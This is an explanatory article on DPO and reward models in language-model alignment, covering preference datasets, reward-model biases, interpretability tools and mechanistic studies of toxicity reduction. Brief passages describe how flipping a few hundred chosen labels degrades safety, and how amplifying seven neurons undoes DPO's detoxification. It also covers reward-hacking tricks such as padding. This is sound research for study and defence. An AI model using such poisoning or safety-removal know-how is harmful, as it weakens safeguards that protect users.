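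Over-optimisation may also be harder to notice with DPO. A developer using PPO can compare the reward model's score with an outside judgement of the same new answers. The usual DPO measurements use stored pairs of answers, so a developer using DPO has to arrange regular tests of newly generated answers during training. The best time to stop training may come before the first pass through the data ends.

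### Making the preference pairs

Someone or something has to decide which answer in each pair is better. Developers have organised this in several ways:

| Data or model | Source of the answers | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A pool of language models | Scores from GPT-4 |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own recent models | Choices by human annotators |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of models, including its own SFT model | Scores from GPT-4o |
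| Olmo 3, many of the pairs | A large and a small model of one family | The large model's answer always counts as better |

The usual version of UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs. GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt, and each pair consists of the highest-rated answer and one of the others, chosen at random. Lambert and colleagues used much the same method for Tülu 3. In these cases the judge model scores answers much as a reward model would, but only once, before training. The developer doesn't have to train the judge, but has to pay for its ratings and accept its biases.

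Llama 3 shows that a DPO model's pipeline can still include a separately trained reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained one on human preference data. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its latest model and used the reward model to pick the best for SFT. It then trained the policy with DPO, and completed six rounds of this process. Meta also added an SFT term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answers from losing probability.

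For the Olmo 3 pairs in the table, nobody compares the two answers. The developers assume that the large model usually gives the better one. This avoids the work of judging each pair, but it relies on the work that another developer put into training the large model. When the small model's answer is better, the pair is mislabelled and nothing corrects it.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. The reward model may be wrong in some of the other cases, but a second reward model led to similar conclusions. The fifth dataset, which contained only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because errors in code are easier to recognise.

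The choice of dataset made a large difference to the results. Djuhera and colleagues trained two SFT models with DPO on each dataset and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

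DPO training on the Tülu 3 pairs raised the Llama model's score by almost four points. HelpSteer and the code pairs barely raised it, although the code pairs improved the model's programming. Djuhera and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset to make the comparison fair. But Mahadik and colleagues later found that the best settings can change completely with the dataset, so some of these datasets might have produced better results with settings tuned to them.

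Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the best parts of all five. A 70-billion-parameter language model rated the prompts, and the reward model helped to remove pairs with doubtful labels, even though DPO itself doesn't need one. The new dataset was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They found that filtering by prompt quality alone or reward alone was not enough.

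### Bringing sampling back

In standard DPO, the stored answers become less like the policy's own as training changes the policy. Iterative DPO replaces them at intervals. The developer samples new answers from the current policy, has a person, judge or reward model label them, trains on the new pairs with DPO, and repeats. Llama 3's six rounds followed this pattern, and each round of DPO mainly used the most recent preference data.

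Online DPO creates new preference pairs throughout training. In a version Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy immediately trains on the result. This gives DPO on-policy data, which PPO already uses, but also brings back the slow generation that accounts for most of PPO's training time.

If a reward model provides the labels, online DPO keeps the same networks in memory as GRPO with a reward model. The two methods then differ mainly in their loss, since online DPO compares two answers directly and GRPO uses a group average. Iterative DPO is easier to run because the developer can generate and label all the answers for a round before training on them.

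Fresh answers don't solve all of DPO's problems. The pairs of refusals that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe came from that model, and similar pairs become more common as a model improves and its answers become more consistent. Razin and colleagues note that iterative DPO often starts from a model that is already partly aligned, as theirs was. Mohri and Zhong say their result also applies to online methods, because these minimise the same kind of loss at each step.

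### DPO in recent recipes

Published recipes from 2025 mostly use DPO as one stage among several, if they use it at all. Olmo 3, like Tülu 3, uses DPO before reinforcement learning. Meta reversed that order for Llama 4 in April 2025, with a short round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a short round of DPO to correct remaining weaknesses in the model's answers. The 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 describe several stages of SFT and reinforcement learning but no DPO. Both models learned general helpfulness partly from reward models.

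In October 2026, Mahadik and colleagues still describe DPO as widely used, and they base their main experiments on Olmo 3's data. However, this evidence comes largely from models whose developers publish their methods. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most developers of leading models do not disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders cannot tell how much a reward model contributed to them.

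## Are the learned preferences easier to inspect with or without a separate reward model?

Christian and colleagues object that DPO leaves no reward model to inspect, which matters only if people can learn something useful by inspecting one. A reward model is at least convenient for experiments, because it will score any answer, so an investigator can change one word and see how much the score changes. Several groups have run such experiments, and the results show what developers lose by using DPO.

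### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all based on Gemma 2 or versions of Llama 3. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which gave about 128,000 answers for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model.

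Even two models from the same developer gave very different results. The one with 2 billion parameters scored "LOVE" and "felicity" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. It also put "blacks" near the bottom, next to words for killers and massacres. The one with 3 billion scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals".

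Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused this. If words for minority groups appear mainly in offensive answers that labellers rejected, a reward model can learn to penalise the words themselves. This explanation is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly to confirm it.

The researchers also compared the models with EloEverything, a website that had collected 1.8 million choices from visitors about which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The rank correlation between the reward models and the website's users averaged 0.29, meaning that a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models typically agreed on about 78% of pairs. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users aren't a representative sample,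 and they saw pictures that the models did not, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of over 6,000 places.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For questions about the "best" thing, this was true of all ten models, but of only two after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. For questions about the "worst" thing, it was true of seven models before that adjustment and eight after. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit some of their preference for common words from the language models they started as. Reward models that shared a base model also gave more similar rankings, even after adjusting for their leaderboard positions.

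A one-token answer is very different from the full answers that these models learned to score. Christian and colleagues also used an automatic search to find longer answers with extreme scores, and many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical. A policy under a KL penalty would rarely write such text. The researchers didn't train policies with these reward models, so their results show biases in the reward models but not how many of those biases would reach a chatbot.

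### Looking inside the reward model

An investigator who knows that a reward model penalises a word still doesn't know how the network arrives at the penalty. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model called SARM to make this easier to see. Its score is a weighted sum of the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in the answer:

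reward = sum of (feature strength × feature weight).

Researchers built a reward model by cutting off a Llama 3 model at its middle layer and attaching a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that they had trained on web text. They then trained the remaining layers and the feature weights on preference pairs, and used GPT-4o to describe features based on the passages that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming had a weight of +0.0008, so it raised the score, while a feature for harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.0009, so it lowered the score.

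A developer can change what SARM rewards by editing these weights. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, scores rose for good answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for other answers. Editing the weight has no effect where the feature is inactive, so the test mainly shows that this feature is active on the answers that should score higher.

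SARM was also accurate. Its largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. A conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, scored 72.3. Replacing the trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's trained features helped it judge answers.

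The formula is simple, but the explanations can be long. By the paper's settings, the largest version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active at once, so a full explanation of one score can have 192 terms. The feature names are also approximate. The feature that GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations responds to a warning about sensitive information and to a stock closing line inviting further questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the features to predict the model's scores.

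In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave SAE features a harder test by using them to predict which training data mattered. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained SAEs on the models' activations. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They then scored each preference pair by how clearly these features separated the safer answer from the other one.

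If the features reflect what a reward model has learned about safety, swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retraining should harm safety and little else. Shi and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels and compared the result with two other ways of choosing the pairs. For the one-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench scores were:

| Labels swapped before training | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
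| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% chosen by the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% chosen by SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Only the pairs chosen by SAFER damaged safety without damaging chat. Swapping 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. This is good evidence that the features correspond to something the model uses, because they predicted the effect of retraining. The features could also help an attacker decide which labels to corrupt.

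SAFER was less effective at improving the data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing more pairs gave smaller gains.

Investigators should check the names that GPT-4o gives to features. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but the feature was more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. The feature may respond to answers that mention a harm in order to condemn it.

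### Correcting a reward model's bias

Many reward models favour answers with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings, over plain answers with the same content. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias without retraining the models. They generated 500 answers in formatted and plain versions and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find ten features that responded consistently to the formatting. They then set those features to zero whenever a reward model scored an answer.

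Removing the ten features from six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B raised their average accuracy from 46.2% to 53.5% on the hard part of the test, where the incorrect answer had the better formatting. On the easy part, where the correct answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0%, presumably because the models relied less on formatting. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only one point. The gap between the easy and hard parts narrowed from 42 points to 30, so removing the features eliminated less than a third of the bias.

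The SAE was necessary. When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers, overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. That difference apparently contained information about answer quality as well as formatting.

The SAEs came from the original Llama model, and they reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Sun and colleagues think the later layers differ because of reward-model training. Their method therefore works best on features that a reward model inherited from Llama and reveals little of what the model learned from the preference pairs. Researchers can apply SAEs to a policy in the same way, but a reward model's single score makes it easier to measure whether an edit has worked.

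### Explaining scores in plain language

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's scores in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt, two answers and which answer scored higher, the explainer suggests reasons for the difference, such as the reward model favouring friendly, conversational wording.

A second language model tests each reason by rewriting the answers. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The researchers then trained the explainer with DPO, using reasons that passed both tests as chosen outputs and reasons that didn't as rejected ones.

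The evaluation covered 300 new pairs of answers, with three reasons for each pair. The best explainer, a four-billion-parameter model, gave reasons that passed both tests 48.4% of the time, compared with 32.3% before DPO and 35.6% for GPT-4o. More than half of the best explainer's reasons therefore failed at least one test. Some of these failures may be due to the rewriter, since it is hard to change one aspect of an answer and nothing else.

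The same explainer's reasons also pointed to the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the explainer already had the information about which answer scored higher.

He and colleagues used the method on 50 pairs of answers to look for flaws in a reward model based on Mistral 7B. They identified six behaviours that seemed to earn reward without improving the answer, including padding, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. They added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations accounted for only about 2.5 points of the gain. For two other reward models, the advantage over ordinary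 data was 3.1 and 0.4 points.

All these methods help a developer find and correct faults in a reward model. However, in their main experiments, none of the five studies trained a policy to see whether the faults or their corrections affect its behaviour.

### Using the implicit reward instead

DPO's implicit reward can also score any answer. It is β times the difference between the answer's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Calculating it requires running two language models instead of one reward model, but no extra training.

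The reference model is essential because an answer's raw probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. Suppose a short answer has a log-probability of −30 under the policy and −34 under the reference model, while a longer one has −80 and −90. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.4 and 1.0, so the longer answer scores higher. Without the reference model, the scores would be −3 and −8, and the shorter answer would appear better.

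Using the wrong reference model also gives misleading results. For example, if an investigator used the base model instead of the SFT model, the score would combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested DPO models alongside separate reward models in *RewardBench*, and found that the DPO models were less accurate without the reference model. Some developers had released DPO models without documenting which reference model they used, so outsiders can't calculate the implicit reward correctly. But outsiders often can't inspect a separate reward model either. Christian and colleagues say researchers have studied reward models so little largely because few have been publicly available.

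The implicit reward shows what preference training changed, which is only part of what a policy favours. Suppose SFT taught a model to end every reply with an offer of further help, and DPO did not change this habit. The offer would have an implicit reward of about zero, even though the policy almost always makes it. To find habits like this, an investigator has to look at the policy's own answers or probabilities.

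Scoring every token that could begin an answer would take much less computation with an implicit reward. A language model calculates the probability of every possible next token in a single run, so this would need only one run of the policy and one of the reference model, whereas Christian and colleagues had to score each one-token answer separately. They also looked at the probabilities of fine-tuned language models, and found that common openings such as "The" and "A" dominated. Comparing these probabilities with a reference model's should remove much of this effect, because the reference model would favour the same openings.

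### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models and DPO policies on the same preference pairs, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They then compared how often each kind of reward was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

Lin and colleagues found that a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. The separate model also did better when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

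These differences affect training when developers use the reward to label new answers for iterative DPO. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B, comparing each resulting policy's answers with GPT-4's and adjusting for length. After ordinary DPO, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

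The researchers chose their training settings using a single dataset, UltraFeedback. DPO's best settings vary with the dataset, so better tuning might have reduced the gap. But the separate reward model did better so consistently on unfamiliar data that tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A separate reward model calculates its score from an internal vector that represents the whole prompt and answer. Answers with similar meanings can have similar vectors even when they share few words. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens in the answer. Training that makes "I can't help with that" more probable may therefore do little to raise the probability of "This isn't something I'm able to assist with".

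Their experiments support this account. Implicit rewards generalised worse than separate reward models when the wording of the answers changed, for example through paraphrasing or translation, but about as well or better when the subject changed. The latter finding seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' result with news articles, so an implicit reward is not always worse on unfamiliar prompts.

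They also found that a model could learn to judge answers through its implicit reward without learning to generate correct ones. This is evidence against a common explanation for the gap, that a DPO model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

The implicit reward's lower accuracy is not always a fault for someone inspecting the policy. If it scores a bad answer above a good one, preference training has shifted the policy towards the bad answer relative to the good one. A separate reward model might rank the two correctly, in which case its scores would not show this shift. But an implicit reward that depends on wording is harder to summarise. An investigator might conclude that a policy favours refusals when it favours certain phrases used in refusals.

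### Scores for individual tokens

The implicit reward has an advantage that the usual separate reward model lacks. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward divides exactly into a score for each token:

token score = β × log(policy's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token),

where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. A standard reward model gives only one usable score, at the end of an answer. Token scores might therefore show which part of an answer earned or lost reward.

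Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, explain why this could work even though labellers judge only whole answers. For the optimal policy,

token score = reward given at this token + prospects after it − prospects before it.

"Prospects" here means the value of continuing from that point as well as possible, allowing for the KL penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is 1, and the reference model has an even chance of writing the token that makes the answer correct. Before that token, the prospects are log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) ≈ 0.62. The right token raises them to 1 and so scores 0.38, while a wrong token lowers them to 0 and scores −0.62. If nothing afterwards can change the outcome, every later token scores zero and the decisive token gets the whole score.

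The researchers illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job. They introduced errors in the salary and job level, then used a DPO-trained model to score each token. The scores were low where the errors were, and the other tokens' scores changed little. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one example how often the method finds the right token.

They also found that summaries improved when they searched several possible continuations for the most probable one. This suggests that the probabilities contain information about the quality of the finished answer, though it doesn't test the scores of individual tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides more support. In that study, models were trained on labels for complete maths solutions, and using the log ratios to score each step helped to select correct solutions. However,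 scores can help to choose between solutions without identifying the step that went wrong.

A more direct test would be to plant errors in many answers and measure how often the lowest score falls on the error. The wording would also have to vary, because the results of Razin, Lin and colleagues suggest that a token could score badly just for being an unusual way to make a correct point. The formula in terms of prospects is exact only for the optimal policy, and a DPO-trained network may be far from optimal.

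An investigator can calculate token scores for a PPO-trained policy as well as a DPO-trained one. With PPO, a sudden drop in the value network's estimate partway through an answer could also indicate a mistake, although developers often discard this network after training.

### Whether the policy has learned what the reward model rewards

A reward model's scores are easy to measure, but the reasons for them are hard to find. SARM makes the last step of the calculation clear, but the layers that produce its features are as opaque as those of any other language model. Christian and colleagues are right that the reward model is an explicit object that investigators can test, but it is also a second network that they have to explain.

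The policy may also fail to learn what the reward model rewards. In PPO, an extreme score for an answer that the policy never writes has no direct effect. The low score for "homosexuals" might never influence a policy if the word didn't come up in training. But if the reward model also gives a low score to a sensible answer about gay history, and the policy generates such answers, PPO will make them less likely. An investigator has to examine the policy to tell these cases apart.

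Optimising a policy against a reward model can also expose faults in the reward model that nobody has thought to look for, as happened when Huang and colleagues obtained summaries without spaces.

A team that uses DPO can train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs just for inspection. The team could then use SAFER to look for influential pairs or RewardExplainer to suggest possible biases. This doesn't require PPO, but it uses up some of the compute that DPO saves, because training a reward model can take about as long as DPO itself.

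This diagnostic reward model would show what one network had learned from the data, but it would not be used to train the policy. Christian and colleagues found large differences even between reward models with similar training, so the diagnostic model might have a bias that the policy lacks. In RLHF with a reward model, a bias in the reward model could at least have influenced the policy, because the policy was trained using that model's scores.

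A team could check the diagnostic model by comparing its ranking of many new answers with the implicit reward's. If both score confident wording higher, the bias probably comes from the preference data or from the model both were initialised from. If only the diagnostic model does, changing the data based on its scores may not help the policy. After PPO, differences between the two rankings can also show which of the reward model's preferences the policy failed to learn.

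### Reading the preference data

Both pipelines start from preference pairs, which developers can study without training either kind of model. Reading a sample is the simplest method, but patterns across tens of thousands of pairs are hard to spot this way, so researchers have developed automatic methods to summarise them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as one of compression. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers using a written list of principles. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that could have produced them. A language model suggests principles that might explain individual choices, and the program groups similar principles and keeps those that best predict the choices. It then gives the final list to a language model and measures how many of the original choices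 that model can reproduce.

Checking whether the principles predict what labellers chose is a good test of an explanation, but a principle can predict the labels without being the labellers' reason. If correct answers in a dataset are usually longer, "choose the longer answer" could predict the labels well even if people chose the answers because they were correct.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead use SAEs in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to find features that differ between the two answers in each pair. They describe these features in words and estimate how each one affects people's choices. This lets them distinguish the preferences that a dataset could reveal from those its labellers expressed. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, the data contain no evidence about whether people value politeness.

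Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what less interpretable models could predict about people's choices. People's preferences were sometimes opposite in different datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal answers, while labellers for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset disliked them. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. This probably explains why training on their votes made the models in Ivison and colleagues' comparison less safe. Movva and colleagues found that relabelling the harmful examples substantially improved safety without reducing general performance.

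A developer can make such corrections before choosing between DPO and PPO. But the data alone can't show which pattern a network will learn when several fit the labels, or how it will treat answers that nobody compared. If labellers mostly chose answers that were both correct and well formatted, a developer would still have to test the trained models on answers that were correct but plain. The developer can run that test on a separate reward model before training the policy, but with DPO they have to train the policy at least partly first, or train a diagnostic reward model.

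## What does DPO change inside a model?

Researchers have looked most closely at how DPO reduces toxic language. Toxicity is convenient to study because a classifier can score it automatically, and many toxic words are easy to recognise in a model's weights.

### Finding toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They concentrated on the feed-forward blocks, each of which contains 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its response:

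activation = f(key vector · residual stream),

neuron's contribution = activation × value vector.

The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. Each neuron's value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the tokens that a neuron promotes.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One of these, in layer 19, promotes swear words, and others promote milder abuse, such as "arrogant", "idiots" and "coward".

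To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, they subtracted them from the residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting only the value vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305.

For the DPO training, they made 24,576 preference pairs with sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen answer was GPT-2's usual continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation they had pushed towards toxicity using the probe. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, when its toxicity score was 0.208. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the trained model wrote "work", followed by a line about being a longtime fan.

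### How GPT-2 avoids toxic text after DPO

DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights before and after DPO by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every similarity was above 0.99, including those for the toxic value vectors. The trained model could still produce toxic text through the same neurons, but those neurons now activated less.

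The toxic neurons activated less because their input had changed. DPO had added a fairly consistent shift to the residual stream at layer 19, moving it away from these neurons' key vectors. Lee and colleagues describe this as a learned offset that bypasses the toxic neurons.

The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers, mostly in neurons that are inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation, so changing its value vector moves the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by 0.01 against the direction of the offset. The neuron then contributes 0.001 to the offset, and a thousand such neurons together contribute 1.

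If the toxic neurons are intact but inactive, it should be possible to switch them back on. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons closest to the probe's direction and made their key vectors ten times as long. For a neuron whose dot product with the residual stream was 0.2, this would raise the dot product to 2 and the activation from about 0.12 to about 1.95. The model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its score before DPO, and its ability to predict ordinary text was unaffected.

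The experiment undid the training by changing only seven of the model's almost 100,000 neurons. This suggests why users can often get round safety training with carefully written prompts, and why a little further fine-tuning can remove it. The experiment shows that these seven neurons can still make the model toxic, but not that DPO made it less toxic by quietening them. Turning up a few toxic neurons far enough might produce toxic text however DPO had worked.

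### Repeating the test on four models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* measures how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity the toxic neurons account for. Its researchers, from Oxford, Harvard and Jagiellonian University, studied GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, using the same preference pairs and test prompts but a different toxicity classifier.

They chose the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. In the original model, they set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter selection, limited to neurons that clearly promote toxic words, accounted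 for about 20% of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

The rest of the effect was spread across the feed-forward neurons in every layer. Between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to the toxicity direction after DPO and the others contributed more, but the total contribution fell.

The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups. Some value vectors point towards toxicity and others away from it, and a neuron of either kind can have a positive or a negative activation:

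| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change with DPO | Share in Llama 3.1 8B | Share in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons in the top row. In Llama, patching all of the roughly 61,000 neurons in that row lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488. Patching all four groups lowered it to 0.278, close to DPO's 0.241. In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the patch left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic.

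The four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so it isn't surprising that copying their changes makes the model less toxic. The pattern in the third column also follows from how the neurons were selected. The value vectors barely changed, so a neuron that points towards toxicity could contribute less only if its activation fell. The patching still shows that changes in feed-forward activations are enough to produce most of the effect, and that the neurons with obviously toxic words account for a small part of it.

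A second experiment provides better evidence, because it didn't use any information from the DPO-trained models. The researchers took the 55% of neurons in each group that were most closely aligned with the toxicity direction, whether positively or negatively. They shifted each activation by 1% of its size, downwards if the neuron pointed towards toxicity and upwards if it pointed away. If DPO works through many small changes, this should have a similar effect:

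| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| 1% shifts in 55% of neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 1% shifts matched or beat DPO on all four models, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text less well than after DPO. Still, the researchers had used their explanation to correctly predict the result of an intervention.

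### What the revision changed

Both studies found that DPO barely changes the weights, leaves the model able to produce toxic text, and spreads its effect over many neurons. Lee and colleagues thought the many small changes mattered because they kept a few toxic neurons from activating. But *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* finds that the small changes mostly reduce toxicity directly, by together shifting the residual stream away from it.

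Lee and colleagues' measurements have held up. The toxic neurons exist, they respond less after DPO, and amplifying seven of them brings the toxicity back. The mistake was to infer that this weaker response was the main cause of the drop in toxicity. Finding that mistake required an experiment that measured the neurons' share of the effect, which repeating the original experiments more carefully would not have done.

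Testing on GPT-2 medium also made the original explanation look better than it was. Toxic neurons accounted for more of the effect in that model than in any of the other three, and about eight times as much as in Llama.

The newer account is more complete but harder to use. An investigator could read through the words promoted by 128 neurons in an afternoon. The four groups in Llama contain about 239,000 neurons, and the account describes them only by their common tendency. It predicts the effect of shifting them all slightly, but it doesn't explain what most of them do.

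This account may need revising too, because its four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers split it into three directions in GPT-2, for different kinds of toxic language, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the groups no longer made sense. In both studies, a toxicity probe had also helped to write the rejected answers in the preference pairs. DPO was therefore pushing the model away from much the same direction that the researchers later used to look for its effects, and the effects of training on ordinary preference data might be less clear-cut.

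### DPO as a constant push

Many neurons can add to the same direction in the residual stream, so an effect can involve hundreds of thousands of neurons and still have a simple overall form. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO's effect is simple in this way, and that DPO steers a model's activations along a small number of directions rather than rewriting what the model believes.

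Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out the derivation behind this view. Suppose two answers consist of one token each. Write h for the model's final internal vector after the prompt, and e for a token's output vector. Then

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = h · (e of chosen − e of rejected).

The quickest way to widen this gap by changing h is to move it along the difference between the two output vectors. Razin and colleagues relied on the same subtraction to explain why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. If the best direction is roughly the same for every preference pair, DPO's overall effect is

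h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + constant × fixed direction.

The equation for the gap is exact, but it gives a different direction for each pair of tokens. Suppose one pair has a difference of (1, −1) and another has (−1, 0). Their average is (0, −0.5). Adding this average to h widens the gap by 0.5 for the first pair and leaves it unchanged for the second. Jafari and colleagues point out that a common direction therefore requires a further assumption, which holds at best for small changes. In answers of several tokens, the equation applies exactly only at the point where the two answers first differ. Adding the same vector to h every time also can't make a model behave differently in different contexts, for example by refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless one that uses similar words.

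The toxicity experiments offer a partial test. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, the researchers subtracted a fixed multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer's residual stream at every token. They report that this achieved 94% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Gemma, 70% in GPT-2, 63% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. These shares depend on the size of the multiple, which the researchers limited to protect the quality of the text. The probe's direction also came from labelled comments, not from the changes DPO had made. Even so, in every model this one direction accounted for much more of the reduction than the 256 toxic neurons did, though it left up to half unexplained.

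Toxicity may be an easy case, because the model should avoid it in almost any context. Jafari and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviours. They trained small additions to the attention weights of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The training used the standard DPO loss and a mixture of preference pairs for many concepts. For each concept, they compared the average shift in activations with a fixed direction calculated from contrasting examples. The two agreed well for some concepts and poorly for others.

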